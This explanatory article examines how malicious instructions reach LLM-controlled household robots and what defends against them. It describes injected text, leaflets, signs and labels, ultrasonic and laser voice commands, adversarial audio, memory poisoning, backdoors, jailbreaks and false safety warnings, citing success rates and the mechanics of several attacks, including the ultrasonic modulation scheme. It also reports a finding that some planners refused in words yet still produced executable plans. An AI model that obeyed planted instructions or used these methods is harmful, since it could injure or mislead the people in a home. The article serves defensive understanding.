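# Malicious instructions planted in household robots: how they get in, why they can go unnoticed, and what stops them

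## How does a household robot turn words into actions, and where can a planted instruction get in?

A household robot moves around a home and handles the things in it, such as laundry, dishes and toys. Robot vacuum cleaners have done a narrow version of this job for more than twenty years, using fixed programs and a few buttons. Newer robots take orders in ordinary speech. Many of them use a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to work out what steps an order requires and in what sequence. This model is the robot's *planner*.

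If someone slips an instruction into the text that a language model receives, the model may follow it instead of, or as well as, its user's instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. With a chatbot the damage is a false answer or a leaked document, but with a robot it can be physical. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such robots, points out that whether an action is safe can depend on where the robot is. Moving forward is fine on an open floor but can be catastrophic next to a cliff or a person.

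In a hypothetical case, an older man lives alone with a home-help robot. Every evening at nine, the robot fetches his pill box from a kitchen shelf and brings it to the bedroom. One day a parcel arrives with a leaflet in the packing paper, containing a sentence to the effect that the pill box is now kept in the hall cupboard. The man didn't write it, and nobody asked the robot to look for notices. Whether the sentence changes what the robot does at nine depends on how its parts pass information to each other.

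### From a spoken request to a movement

The routine began with a request. The man said, some weeks ago, that he would like his pill box in the bedroom every evening. Microphones turned the sound into a signal, and speech recognition software turned the signal into written words. A good deal gets lost at this step. Unless the designers take trouble to keep them, the speaker's voice and the direction it came from drop out, and what moves on is a line of text. (Some newer models take audio directly and skip the transcript, but the words still end up in the same model as everything else.)

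The text goes to the planner, which breaks the goal into steps: go to the kitchen, find the box, pick it up, go to the bedroom, put it on the bedside table. In a common design, the planner picks from a library of skills, which are small programs for navigating, grasping or placing, and specifies the room and object. Huang and colleagues describe a translation module that then converts each step into a form the hardware accepts, such as a call to the robot's programming interface or a short script. The motor controller drives the wheels, arms and gripper accordingly.

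The loop then repeats. Sensors register what happened, and the planner receives the new state. If the gripper closed on nothing, the planner receives a line reporting the failure and chooses another step. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025), a simulator study of home robots with memory, counted the calls to the language model during chores that involved moving objects around a house. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as planner, a chore with complete instructions took about 16 calls, and one that required two separate memories took about 29. A planted sentence that stays in the planner's input therefore has many chances to affect the robot's actions during a single chore.

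### The other things that feed the planner

The owner's words are only a small part of what the planner receives. It also receives a view of the room, either as camera images or as a written description from a separate vision model, and both can include printed words in view. Online services may supply calendars, messages and web pages. The planner also receives information from *long-term memory*, which the robot stores in one session and retrieves in later ones.

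The simulator study shows one way such a memory can work. The software kept a record of each earlier chore. When a new instruction came in, the software compared it with the stored instructions, using a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and gave the planner the five closest records. The right record was among them 96.5% of the time, compared with 86.1% when the software retrieved only three. Because the comparison measures only similarity of wording, it can't show whether a record came from the owner, a visitor or a leaflet.

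After retrieval, the planner still has to use the records it gets, and in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* it often did not. GPT-4o completed 95.0% of chores when the instruction spelled everything out, 85.1% when it had to draw on one memory and 63.9% when it had to combine two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94.0% to 63.7% to 33.3% across the same three conditions. The right record was always among those the models received, so bad retrieval cannot explain the drop. The models had the most trouble with routines, such as how someone likes a desk laid out for work, and tended to fall back on common sense. They had much less difficulty with the personal meaning of a single object.

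In the pill box example, a planner that ignores true memories will also ignore some planted ones, so an attacker with access to the memory can't be sure of success. But these results come from 2024 models in a simulated robot with perfect vision and motor skills. Manufacturers want planners that use memory reliably, and improving that would also make false memories more effective.

### One stream of text

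The study writes the planner's job as a formula:

π(*I*, *M*, *τₜ*) → *aₜ*

Here *I* is the owner's instruction, *M* the store of memories, and *τₜ* the running record of what the robot has observed and done up to step *t*. The planner π uses these to produce the next action, *aₜ*. The three inputs are separate in the formula, but software joins the instruction, the retrieved memories and the observations into one long sequence, because a language model accepts only a single sequence.

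Designers put the owner's words under one heading and retrieved material under another, insert special markers where a user's turn begins, and add a warning at the top against taking orders from retrieved material. Developers also train models to give some parts of the sequence more weight than others. These measures help somewhat, but the labels are more text in the same sequence. The model has a learned tendency to follow them, and no separate software enforces them.

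Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed fragments of database commands into web forms, and the database executed them. This is called SQL injection, after the command language. The standard fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats what a visitor typed as a command. Language models have no equivalent. For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection the way they mitigated SQL injection.

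Perfect separation may not even be desirable in a household robot. If the man sticks a note on the fridge saying the pill box has moved to the bathroom, a useful robot looks for it there. The leaflet has the same form as the note. It makes a false statement about where something is rather than giving an order, so a rule against obeying printed commands would not stop it. The note and the leaflet differ in who wrote them, and the stream of text does not preserve that information.

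### Robots that skip the written plan

Some robots instead use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and words and outputs movements directly, in many cases with no written list of steps in between. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which is designed to clean homes it has not encountered before, still puts the next subtask into words, such as picking up a pillow, before it generates the movements. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, splits the work between a slow part that handles goals and a fast part that issues robot actions 200 times a second. An array of numbers passes between the two. A successor, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, extends the fast part to the whole body, so that it takes input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and the robot's sense of its own posture, and outputs commands for every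 joint.

A design like Helix does away with the written plan, but it still takes orders as words, and a stranger's order reaches it the same way as the owner's. It may have fewer places where stray text can mix with the order, as long as nobody adds a memory or a conversational model on top. However, it leaves no readable plan for a person or program to inspect before the arm moves.

Commercial robots can also combine the two. According to the manufacturer's product page, 1X's humanoid robot NEO uses a vision-language model called Redwood for chores and a built-in large language model for conversation. The page does not explain how a sentence gets from one model to the other. If the conversational model only handles conversation, false information about the pill box from the leaflet leads to a false answer, but if it also sets Redwood's tasks, the same information sends the robot to the hall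 cupboard.

### Injection, poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks

Researchers use several names for attacks that can all make a robot move in the same wrong way. The attacks differ in where the attacker's influence enters and how long it lasts.

*Direct injection* comes through the channel that carries the user's own orders, as when someone shouts a command through an open window and the robot mistakes it for the owner's. *Indirect injection* comes through material the robot reads, hears or retrieves as information, such as a label, a message or a web page. The leaflet is an example, and so is a radio programme if the robot treats it as information rather than as an order.

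*Memory poisoning* means getting a false fact or an instruction into the robot's long-term memory before the robot next consults it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists repeated unsafe behaviour and a long-term loss of reliability among the dangers of memory poisoning. If the robot stores the leaflet's claim as a fact about the household, the claim remains in memory even if the man throws the leaflet away.

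A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model itself and that appears only when a *trigger* is present, which may be a word, an object or a situation. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which a planner trained this way carried out malicious action sequences in response to commands or surroundings that looked harmless. The attacker doesn't need a leaflet, but does need some influence over how the model is made.

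*Jailbreaking* is often grouped with planted instructions, but it differs in that the attacker is the user, who tries to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules. Work on jailbreaking robots goes back to 2024, when RoboPAIR used one language model to write and revise jailbreak prompts for robots controlled by another. According to Huang and colleagues, BadRobot, from the same year, showed that casual attempts often produced no physical action. In the BadRobot experiments, some planners also refused a command in words but still generated an executable plan for it.

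Jailbreakers face two obstacles that an attacker using the leaflet avoids. First, they want the robot to do something its model has learned to refuse, and the model has not learned to refuse to fetch a pill box. Second, they need a plan that will run. Huang and colleagues explain that tricks borrowed from chatbots often produce plans full of logical errors or calls to functions that the robot does not have. The pill-box robot already carries out a working plan every evening, and the planted sentence only has to change one location in it.

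### What home robots can do in late 2026

Judging by its advertised features, NEO is the closest product a person can buy to the pill-box robot. In their October launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise a robot that accepts a list of chores by voice or app and does them at set times. It would also detect when someone is addressing it, draw on what its cameras show when it talks, recall earlier conversations, and keep grocery lists and reminders. Its schedule, microphone, camera and memory would cover nearly every component of the example. However, Li and colleagues still list robots with memory and tool use as a future development in their diagram of the field.

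These are the manufacturer's own claims, and the robot seems more limited in practice. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that NEO was still on pre-order in the autumn of 2026, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and that the company planned to start US deliveries that year. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, says the Californian factory is already producing robots, but that early owners should expect only basic tasks, with cooking blocked at first. For other tasks, the owner can book a 1X employee to steer the robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset. The owner admits that employee in the app or with a spoken command, so a sentence in the owner's voice, or perhaps in anyone's, can give a remote operator control of the robot.

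Cheaper robots are arriving too. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes a $7,999 wheeled robot without fingers that folds laundry and tidies up. Deliveries were due to begin in September 2026, only in California, according to TechRadar's *Maybe robots don't need legs or fingers to do laundry*. An earlier Isaac acted on voice or text commands and on automations set in an app, according to Weave's description on Y Combinator's *Weave Robotics* page, but it is less certain that Isaac 1 does the same. NORI advertises a two-armed robot for $1,688, shipping in autumn 2026, with a microphone for spoken commands and a marketplace where owners share skills they have trained at home. In China, PrimeBOT began delivering personal robots, priced from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), on 1 October and completed its 10,000th in November, according to a company statement in Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th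 personal robot rolls off production line*. The state-run paper's report covers output and price but gives no details of what the robots do with speech or memory.

The most capable household work on record in 2026 comes from a trial in which Figure had a robot running its Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were absent from the model's training data. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 complete successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. These are company figures without independent review, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes, and the robot is not on sale. They measure how well the robot works in unfamiliar homes and don't show whose instructions it follows. Other major companies are further from putting robots in homes. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus robot to customers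 in late 2027, reports Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Xpeng's co-president expects its humanoid Iron to reach homes in one to two years, according to Poultney (2026) in *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*.

The parts of the pill-box robot exist, and at least one company sells them as a single machine, but the robot is not quite a dependable product.

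### Where the leaflet's sentence could enter

The claim that the pill box has moved need not come on paper. The same sentence could enter the robot at any of these points:

| Point on the pipeline | What normally arrives there | How the sentence could arrive | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone and speech recognition | The man's spoken orders | A loudspeaker or a visitor gives it as an order | Direct injection |
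| App | Typed orders and chore schedules | Someone with access to the account types it | Direct injection |
| Camera | Views of rooms and objects | The robot unpacks the parcel and the leaflet comes into view | Indirect injection |
| Online services | Messages, calendar entries, web pages | A fake delivery notice contains it | Indirect injection |
| Feedback during a chore | The result of the last action | A label on the kitchen shelf comes into view as the robot reaches for the box | Indirect injection |
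| Long-term memory | Facts and routines from earlier sessions | The robot stores the leaflet's claim on Monday and retrieves it on Tuesday | Memory poisoning |
| Model updates and shared skills | New abilities | Someone has trained the detour in, and a trigger sets it off | Backdoor |

Most of these require very little of the attacker. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who know everything about the system, those who know part of it (such as which language model it uses), and those who know only what they can learn by speaking or typing to it. They consider attacks with no inside knowledge the most practical, but often weaker, because they depend on a lot of trial and error. Whoever wrote the leaflet has the further disadvantage of not being in the house to see what the robot does. He could, however, buy the same model and practise at home, and NORI is cheap enough to make that fairly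 easy.

A planted instruction can't enter through the motor controller, because the controller accepts numbers, not sentences. For the same reason, it is a poor place to notice that something has gone wrong. The controller receives the coordinates of the hall cupboard but nothing about the leaflet, and it would receive the same coordinates if the man had moved the box himself.

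## How can a malicious instruction reach the robot by voice or sound?

The simplest way to plant the false claim about the pill box is to say it aloud. If the robot takes orders from any voice in range, a visiting plumber or a voice on television can command it just as the owner can. Voice assistants have had this problem for more than a decade. In June 2014, an actor in a Microsoft commercial gave an Xbox a spoken command, and viewers' consoles responded to it. In January 2017, a news presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa assistant, and the quotation set off dollhouse orders on viewers' devices.

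*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) found that smart speakers at the time did not distinguish between voices by default. Even when owners turned on voice recognition, Google Home and Alexa speakers let an unfamiliar voice unlock a door, though they refused purchases from it, presumably because they couldn't identify which account to bill.

People in the house can hear the plumber give a command, but security researchers have spent years looking for commands that a device picks up and people don't.

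### Ultrasound, lasers and the device's own speaker

People hear sounds up to about 20 kilohertz, or 20,000 vibrations a second. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, moved spoken commands above that limit. They took a recorded command, *m*(*t*), and used it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency *f*:

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(2π*ft*)

A perfect microphone would put out a scaled copy of this signal, and the filter behind it would remove the copy as too high to be speech. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, so their output also contains a little of the signal's square:

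output = *A*·*s*(*t*) + *B*·*s*(*t*)²

Squaring the cosine produces one part at twice the ultrasonic frequency and one slow part, (*B*/2)(1 + *m*(*t*))². The slow part expands to include *B*·*m*(*t*), the original command at its normal pitch, plus some distortion. The filter then removes the ultrasound, but the command is now in the audible band, so it passes through to the speech recogniser.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 16 devices running seven speech recognition systems, and it worked on nearly all of them. The range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres depending on the device, and was 165 centimetres for an Amazon Echo. A portable version, made from a smartphone and less than $3 of extra parts, reached 27 centimetres. An Apple Watch recognised the command to turn on airplane mode every time against office noise, but only 30% of the time against street noise. In a parallel study, *Inaudible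 Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal succeeded every time against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time against an Echo at 2 metres.

Turning up the power doesn't extend the range much, because loudspeakers are also nonlinear and start to leak the command as audible sound. Sugawara and colleagues describe later work that spread the signal over 61 speakers and reached 7.6 metres in open space, but a shorter distance through windows and other barriers. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), several uncoordinated ultrasonic sources can also create audible by-products, which might reveal an attack.

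The best remedy is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus came close in 2017, when Zhang and colleagues could wake its assistant only from 2 centimetres and couldn't get a full command through. They also trained a classifier to detect the distortion that ultrasonic commands leave in the recording. It classified all 14 test samples correctly, but every sample was the same two-word wake phrase.

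*Light Commands*, made public in November 2019, describes an attack that uses no sound. The attacker points a laser at the microphone and varies the laser's brightness in step with a recorded command. Sugawara and colleagues opened up a microphone to find out why this works. The strongest signal came from light hitting the microphone's chip, where it generated small currents that the circuit processed as sound. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, light on the microphone's thin membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate.

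The attack worked on all 17 products the researchers tested. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the US legal limit for laser pointers, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres away, the full length of their corridor. They counted a range as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. They also got a command into a Google Home from a bell tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window. The range for phones was only 5 to 10 metres, even at 60 milliwatts.

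*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) describes an attack that uses an Echo's own speaker, so it needs no laser or second loudspeaker. The attacker gets the Echo to play a recording of the wake word and a command, which its microphone then picks up. A malicious radio app can do this remotely. Someone who has been inside the house can do it over Bluetooth, since pairing took about 25 seconds and required no PIN. The Echo normally turned its volume down when it detected the wake word, which garbled longer commands, but a bug let the attacker prevent this. Using the bug, the researchers switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, placed phone calls in 11 of 15 and bought items in all five.

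They also tried the attack in three volunteer households. Everyone in the same room heard the commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room could make them out. The researchers then ran a second malicious app that impersonated Alexa and intercepted all 41 commands the volunteers gave. The volunteers noticed slow or wrong replies but blamed a bug, and only one restarted the device.

Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity. Esposito and colleagues suggested that assistants ignore a wake word coming from their own speaker and check for low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and human voices don't.

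### What changes when the device can move

None of these experiments used a robot, so applying their results to robots requires inference. A home robot will probably have several microphones, which could help it detect a laser attack. Sound reaches all the microphones, whereas a narrow beam hits only one, so software that compares their signals could reject the command. The smart speakers in *Light Commands* also had several microphones, but evidently didn't compare their signals. An attacker could try to get around such a check with a wider beam. Sugawara and colleagues modified a laser flashlight to light up an entire Google Home from 10 metres, though they did not test it against this kind of check.

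A moving robot is also harder to attack this way, since the attacker has to keep the light on a small hole in its casing. But a robot on its charging stand beside a window is as easy to aim at as a smart speaker.

Comparing the signals from different microphones does little against ultrasound, which reaches all of them as ordinary sound does. Ultrasound's short range also protects a robot less than it protects a smart speaker, because the robot may move close to the attacker's device. Every evening at nine, the pill-box robot would come within arm's length of an ultrasonic speaker hidden behind the kitchen shelf. The noise of the robot's motors might drown out the command, as street noise did with the Apple Watch, but microphones that reject ultrasound would be a better defence.

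Self-issued commands should be the easiest to stop, because the robot's software has a copy of whatever its speaker is playing and can subtract it from what the microphones pick up. This would not help against commands played by a television or a phone on loudspeaker.

An attacker who doesn't mind being overheard can simply say the instruction aloud. Hackers took over a humanoid robot with spoken commands at the GEEKCon security contest. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) treats a robot's sensors in general as a route for prompt injection.

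### False warnings

Someone who only wants the robot to fail doesn't need it to accept a strange order. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested whether short phrases that sound like safety warnings would make a robot stop. The phrases were one to five tokens (words or parts of words) long. Some told the robot to stop, in English or Chinese, and others reported a hazard such as smoke or an overheating motor.

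The robot was simulated. At each step, the planner received a computer-generated picture of a room, the household task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions. The researchers typed the phrases into the transcript and played no sound, so the experiment did not test speech recognition. As planners, they used four models that accept both images and text: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and the open model InternVL3.5-38B. The Google and OpenAI models are lighter versions in their families, and stronger planners may behave differently.

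Across all models and conditions, the most effective phrase was a direct order to stop, which stopped the robot in 33.9% of trials. Most of the hazard reports stopped it in less than 5% of trials, but the report of an overheating motor did so in 10.9%. Steinberg and Gal's explanation is that a camera can show there is no spill on the floor but can't show the temperature of a motor. This can't be the full explanation, since gas is invisible too and the gas-leak warning stopped the robot in only 3.8% of trials.

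Those averages include weak phrases and defended robots. With one of the six most effective phrases, the success rate ranged from 38.3% for InternVL3.5 to 74.2% for Gemini-3-Flash. Using two different phrases raised it to between 65.8% and 96.7%, while saying the same phrase twice often did no better than saying it once. The models' written reasoning suggests that variety helped because they tended to treat two different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, although both came from the same attacker. Steinberg and Gal's figures for these six phrases show that variety's advantage over repetition ranged from almost nothing to about 2.7 times, which is smaller than the two to eight times they claim.

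A model that heeds warnings is exposed to this attack because a false warning can use exactly the same words as a true one. The attacker relies on the model's caution, which a jailbreaker would have to get past. Filtering out the word "stop" would defeat many of the phrases, but it would also make the robot ignore someone shouting it because their hand is caught. Stopping is also the one order a household would want its robot to take from a stranger.

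Steinberg and Gal tested whether safety training caused the weakness by using a version of Qwen3-VL with its trained refusal of harmful requests removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. In this model, at least, the weakness seems to come from a more general tendency to follow instructions, so removing the safety training would not fix it.

### Does it help to separate or distrust the audio?

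The study compared three ways of sending the owner's orders to the planner. In the first, a single transcript contained everyone's speech, including the owner's. In the second, software labelled the owner's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown. In the third, the owner's orders arrived as text through a separate trusted channel, and the transcript contained only other speech.

The separate channel worked best: attacks succeeded 2.2% to 3.9% of the time, compared with 6.7% to 12.2% for the shared transcript. Labelling the speakers had mixed results. It cut InternVL3.5's rate from 11.8% to 4.9% and made almost no difference to GPT-5-Nano, while Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL stopped slightly more often with the labels. Like the markers around retrieved text, the labels are only more text for the model to process.

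Steinberg and Gal also wrote seven versions of the planner's standing instructions. They count all seven as defences, although one is an ordinary home-robot prompt that serves as the baseline. Because a robot can waste time without stopping, they measured disruption as well, meaning any trial in which the robot stopped, alerted a person or merely acknowledged the warning instead of getting on with its task. The results below are for the five most effective phrases:

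| Standing instruction | Stopped, average of four models | Disrupted: Gemini-3-Flash | Disrupted: GPT-5-Nano | Disrupted: InternVL3.5 | Disrupted: Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt (baseline) | 67.6% | 77.0% | 70.4% | 45.0% | 96.0% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 31.0% | 10.8% | 71.0% | 86.0% |
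| Slow down and ask, but don't stop | 24.2% | 53.0% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 100.0% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 21.0% | 14.2% | 34.0% | 100.0% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 5.0% | 26.7% | 34.0% | 98.0% |
| Wait for three signals in five seconds | 9.1% | 39.0% | 5.4% | 32.0% | 87.0% |

The registered-voice rule did little because a planner that receives only text can't check whose voice it was. That check has to happen before or during transcription. Waiting for three signals gave the lowest stop rate, but an attacker who learns of the rule can play three warnings. No instruction worked well for every model. For example, checking against the camera helped GPT-5-Nano a great deal but made InternVL3.5 worse.

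When the planner was told to distrust all audio, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. This includes Gemini-3-Flash, for which the instruction otherwise seemed to work. Qwen3-VL mostly stopped halting, but in 88% of trials it acknowledged the warning and said it would not act on it. Each acknowledgement used a step that should have gone to the task.

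The disruption figures make the attack look somewhat worse than it is. Qwen3-VL often stalled without an attack, and subtracting those cases reduces its 98% disruption rate under the distrust instruction to 31.5 percentage points. Some disruption is also sensible. With a shared transcript, the gas-leak warning stopped the robot in 5% of trials and disrupted it in 59%, but a robot that picks up a report of gas probably should tell someone.

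Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on standing instructions alone. Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the planner, such as voice verification at the speech recogniser, a separate classifier or a hardware interlock, but they didn't test any of them. They also concede that someone close enough to hide a loudspeaker could block the robot's path or unplug it instead. An attacker who broke into an online transcription service, however, could send false warnings to many robots at once, and in the pill-box house a warning timed for nine could stop the pills from arriving.

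### When the model takes in sound directly

If a robot transcribes speech first, an attacker needs a sound that the speech recogniser will transcribe as the intended words, and a person or program can inspect the resulting text. Some models skip the transcript and convert sound directly into tokens or lists of numbers, which they process together with text. A recording can therefore influence these models without containing any words that a listener would notice.

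Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, built such recordings. They started with harmless audio and had a program adjust it repeatedly until the model's response contained an instruction they had chosen, which the model then treated as the user's own. They trained each recording against many user requests, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user would ask. They also made the changes sound like a room's natural echo so that listeners wouldn't get suspicious.

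The attack worked on all 13 models tested, with average success rates of 79% to 96% on user requests not used in the training. Success meant that the model misbehaved as intended, in ways that ranged from refusing a request to misusing a tool. The attack also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run unauthorised searches, download malicious files and email out user information. By contrast, the disguised commands that Esposito and colleagues tried on the Echo in 2022 rarely worked.

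Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can examine the target model's internal workings. This is realistic for many models, since developers often publish them or close relatives of them, but Steinberg and Gal's attacker needs far less access. In Chen and colleagues' scenarios, the audio also reaches the model as a digital file or stream, such as an uploaded recording, an online meeting or a clip that an agent fetches from the web. A robot listening across a kitchen would receive the same recording mixed with echoes and motor noise, which could spoil the attacker's fine adjustments to the sound. But if the owner asks the robot to summarise a voice message, the file can go straight into the model.

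## How can a malicious instruction reach the robot as text?

Planting text takes much less engineering than attacking with ultrasound or altered audio. The attacker writes a sentence and puts it where the robot will read it. Some kinds of text require the attacker to enter the house, while others require only an email address.

### Who can put text in front of the robot

A guest, a cleaner or a plumber can stick a note on the fridge or a label on a shelf in a few seconds, with no technical skill. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a simulator study of misleading stickers, assumes an attacker who can reach the tables, chairs and floors but not the robot's software. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), set in a simulated kitchen, includes notices on counters and labels on appliances. A label can also come from the company that packed a product, and then the same text enters every household that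 buys it.

An attacker can send the text in a parcel without entering the home. The leaflet's sender needed only the man's postal address and a robot that would look at the packing paper. Text on a screen can also reach the robot from outside the home if the robot's camera faces the screen. An advertiser or video maker can put words on the television, but only for as long as the picture lasts.

Messages, calendar entries and web pages reach the robot through its online accounts. Anyone with the man's phone number or email address can send him a message, and often a calendar invitation. An attacker who uses a web page doesn't need to know anything about him, but has to publish the page or add a comment to an existing one, then wait for the robot to look it up.

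The robot's software also writes text for the planner. Many planners take text as input rather than raw distance readings, so a program turns the readings into a short description of which directions are clear. An attacker generally has to get into the robot's internal network or a program running on it to falsify that description.

### Signs that misdirected drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed instructions on drones and cars. They did not test a home robot. Their targets used vision-language models, which take in pictures and words together. The paper describes such a model with a formula that amounts to this:

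*y* = *L*(*V*(*I*), *T*(*p*))

Here *p* is the written prompt, including the operator's task, and *I* is the camera image. *T* converts the prompt into lists of numbers, and *V* converts the image into lists of the same kind. The language model *L* combines the two and produces the answer, *y*. If the image contains a legible sign, the meaning of its words can reach *L* in much the same form as the operator's words. Whether the model treats the sign's words as part of the scene or as an instruction depends on its training.

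The researchers searched for effective signs in two stages. In the first, another language model proposed short phrases. The researchers pasted each phrase onto pictures of the scene, recorded the target model's answers and fed the results back to improve the next proposal. In the second, an optimisation program varied the phrase and the colours together to find the combination that produced the attacker's chosen answer on as many pictures as possible. The attacker didn't need access to the model's internal workings, but did need to know the system's standing instructions and be able to query the model many times.

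In one task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two rooftops, and the sign was on the crowded one. In another, DriveLM, a driving system that answers questions about the views from six cameras, had to choose a manoeuvre. In the third, a drone running the tracking program CloudTrack looked for a police car, and the attacker put text on a civilian one. Finally, the researchers printed signs on paper and tested them on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, such as an order to drive on.

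| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a rooftop | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Car chooses a manoeuvre | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone identifies a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

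The first three rows come from pictures the optimisation program had not worked on, with the sign added digitally. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 95.5% for the police-car task. The paper's introduction gives the same figure, but its results tables show about 92% at most.

InternVL2.5, a small open model, often gave the dangerous answer with no sign present, so the signs raised its rate of dangerous answers by only 18 to 52 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead on new pictures because it reads text better. If so, improving a robot's ability to read could make it more vulnerable to signs.

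A hand-held sign with an obvious command often failed. In one example, DriveLM kept the car stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with a command to go, then had it proceed when the researchers changed the sign's colours but not its word. In the rooftop task with GPT-4o, well-chosen phrases succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours. A poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. The researchers told UC Santa Cruz that they don't yet know why appearance matters so much.

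GPT-4o's explanations for the robotic car are worrying because they mention the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then cite the sign as evidence that moving forward is safe.

The robotic-car test is the closest of these to a home setting because it used paper signs, an ordinary camera and an indoor hallway. But the car chose between a few driving commands, and its task gave it no reason to distrust a sign. A household planner has a longer chore to complete and more ways to check a claim. For example, the pill-box robot could look on the usual shelf before going to the hall cupboard.

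### A simulated robot that follows labels

Some robots use a separate program to read printed words and pass them to the planner as text. Dorzhiev tested this arrangement on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. It ran on ROS 2, a common software framework that lets a robot's parts exchange messages. The planner received the words from a label and chose a movement. An attack counted as successful if the robot moved towards zone B when it should have gone to zone A.

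Dorzhiev tested three attack wordings 100 times each on five models. One bluntly asked the model to ignore earlier instructions, and the other two imitated the formatting that developers use for system messages and user instructions. Llama-3.3-70B followed all three every time, and so did Gemma-3n, which is about one-seventeenth its size. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B never followed the blunt version but always followed the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the three wordings in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. The smaller models were therefore not consistently easier to attack, though the models also differed in training and hosting.

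These rates are weaker evidence about the leaflet than they seem, because the label in the experiment also gave the robot its legitimate order. The correct destination and the attacker's destination therefore arrived in the same piece of text. A warehouse robot might well get its orders this way, but the pill-box robot gets its order from the man. For the attack to work, its planner would have to follow instructions from a leaflet that nobody had told it to obey.

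The camera test was also limited. Dorzhiev gave the reading software five computer-generated images, one of them blurred, and it read all five well enough to preserve the instructions. The test did not include photographs of real printed text, such as a crumpled leaflet under a kitchen lamp. Dorzhiev also built a filter that blocked the familiar attacks but missed some reworded or disguised ones.

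To test the audio channel, Dorzhiev had a speech generator read the same three attacks aloud, and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, transcribed each recording once. He then submitted each transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. Two attacks succeeded every time, and the third succeeded 29 times and failed once because the model replied too late. Whisper's transcript of the third attack had a word error rate of 92% but still contained the words for the new destination. The recordings had no motor noise or echo, and replaying fixed transcripts did not measure how often a microphone would capture the command.

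The third channel carried false data instead of an instruction. The robot's laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to objects in every direction. A program sorted 360 readings into eight sectors and added a description of each sector to the planner's standing prompt. Dorzhiev published fabricated readings on the robot's internal message system. The planner turned left when the readings showed an obstacle in front. It stopped when they showed obstacles in every direction, and also when they showed a clear path ahead but obstacles in the other seven sectors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did what the attacker wanted in all 30 runs of each version.

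This 100% is not surprising, as Dorzhiev acknowledges. The planner had no second source to compare with the fabricated readings, and if the readings were true, it should turn away from the obstacle. The attack also requires a lot of access. Anyone who can publish false scanner readings on an unprotected ROS 2 system can also send commands directly to the wheels. ROS 2 has authentication and encryption that would block this, but Dorzhiev notes that they are off in the usual configuration.

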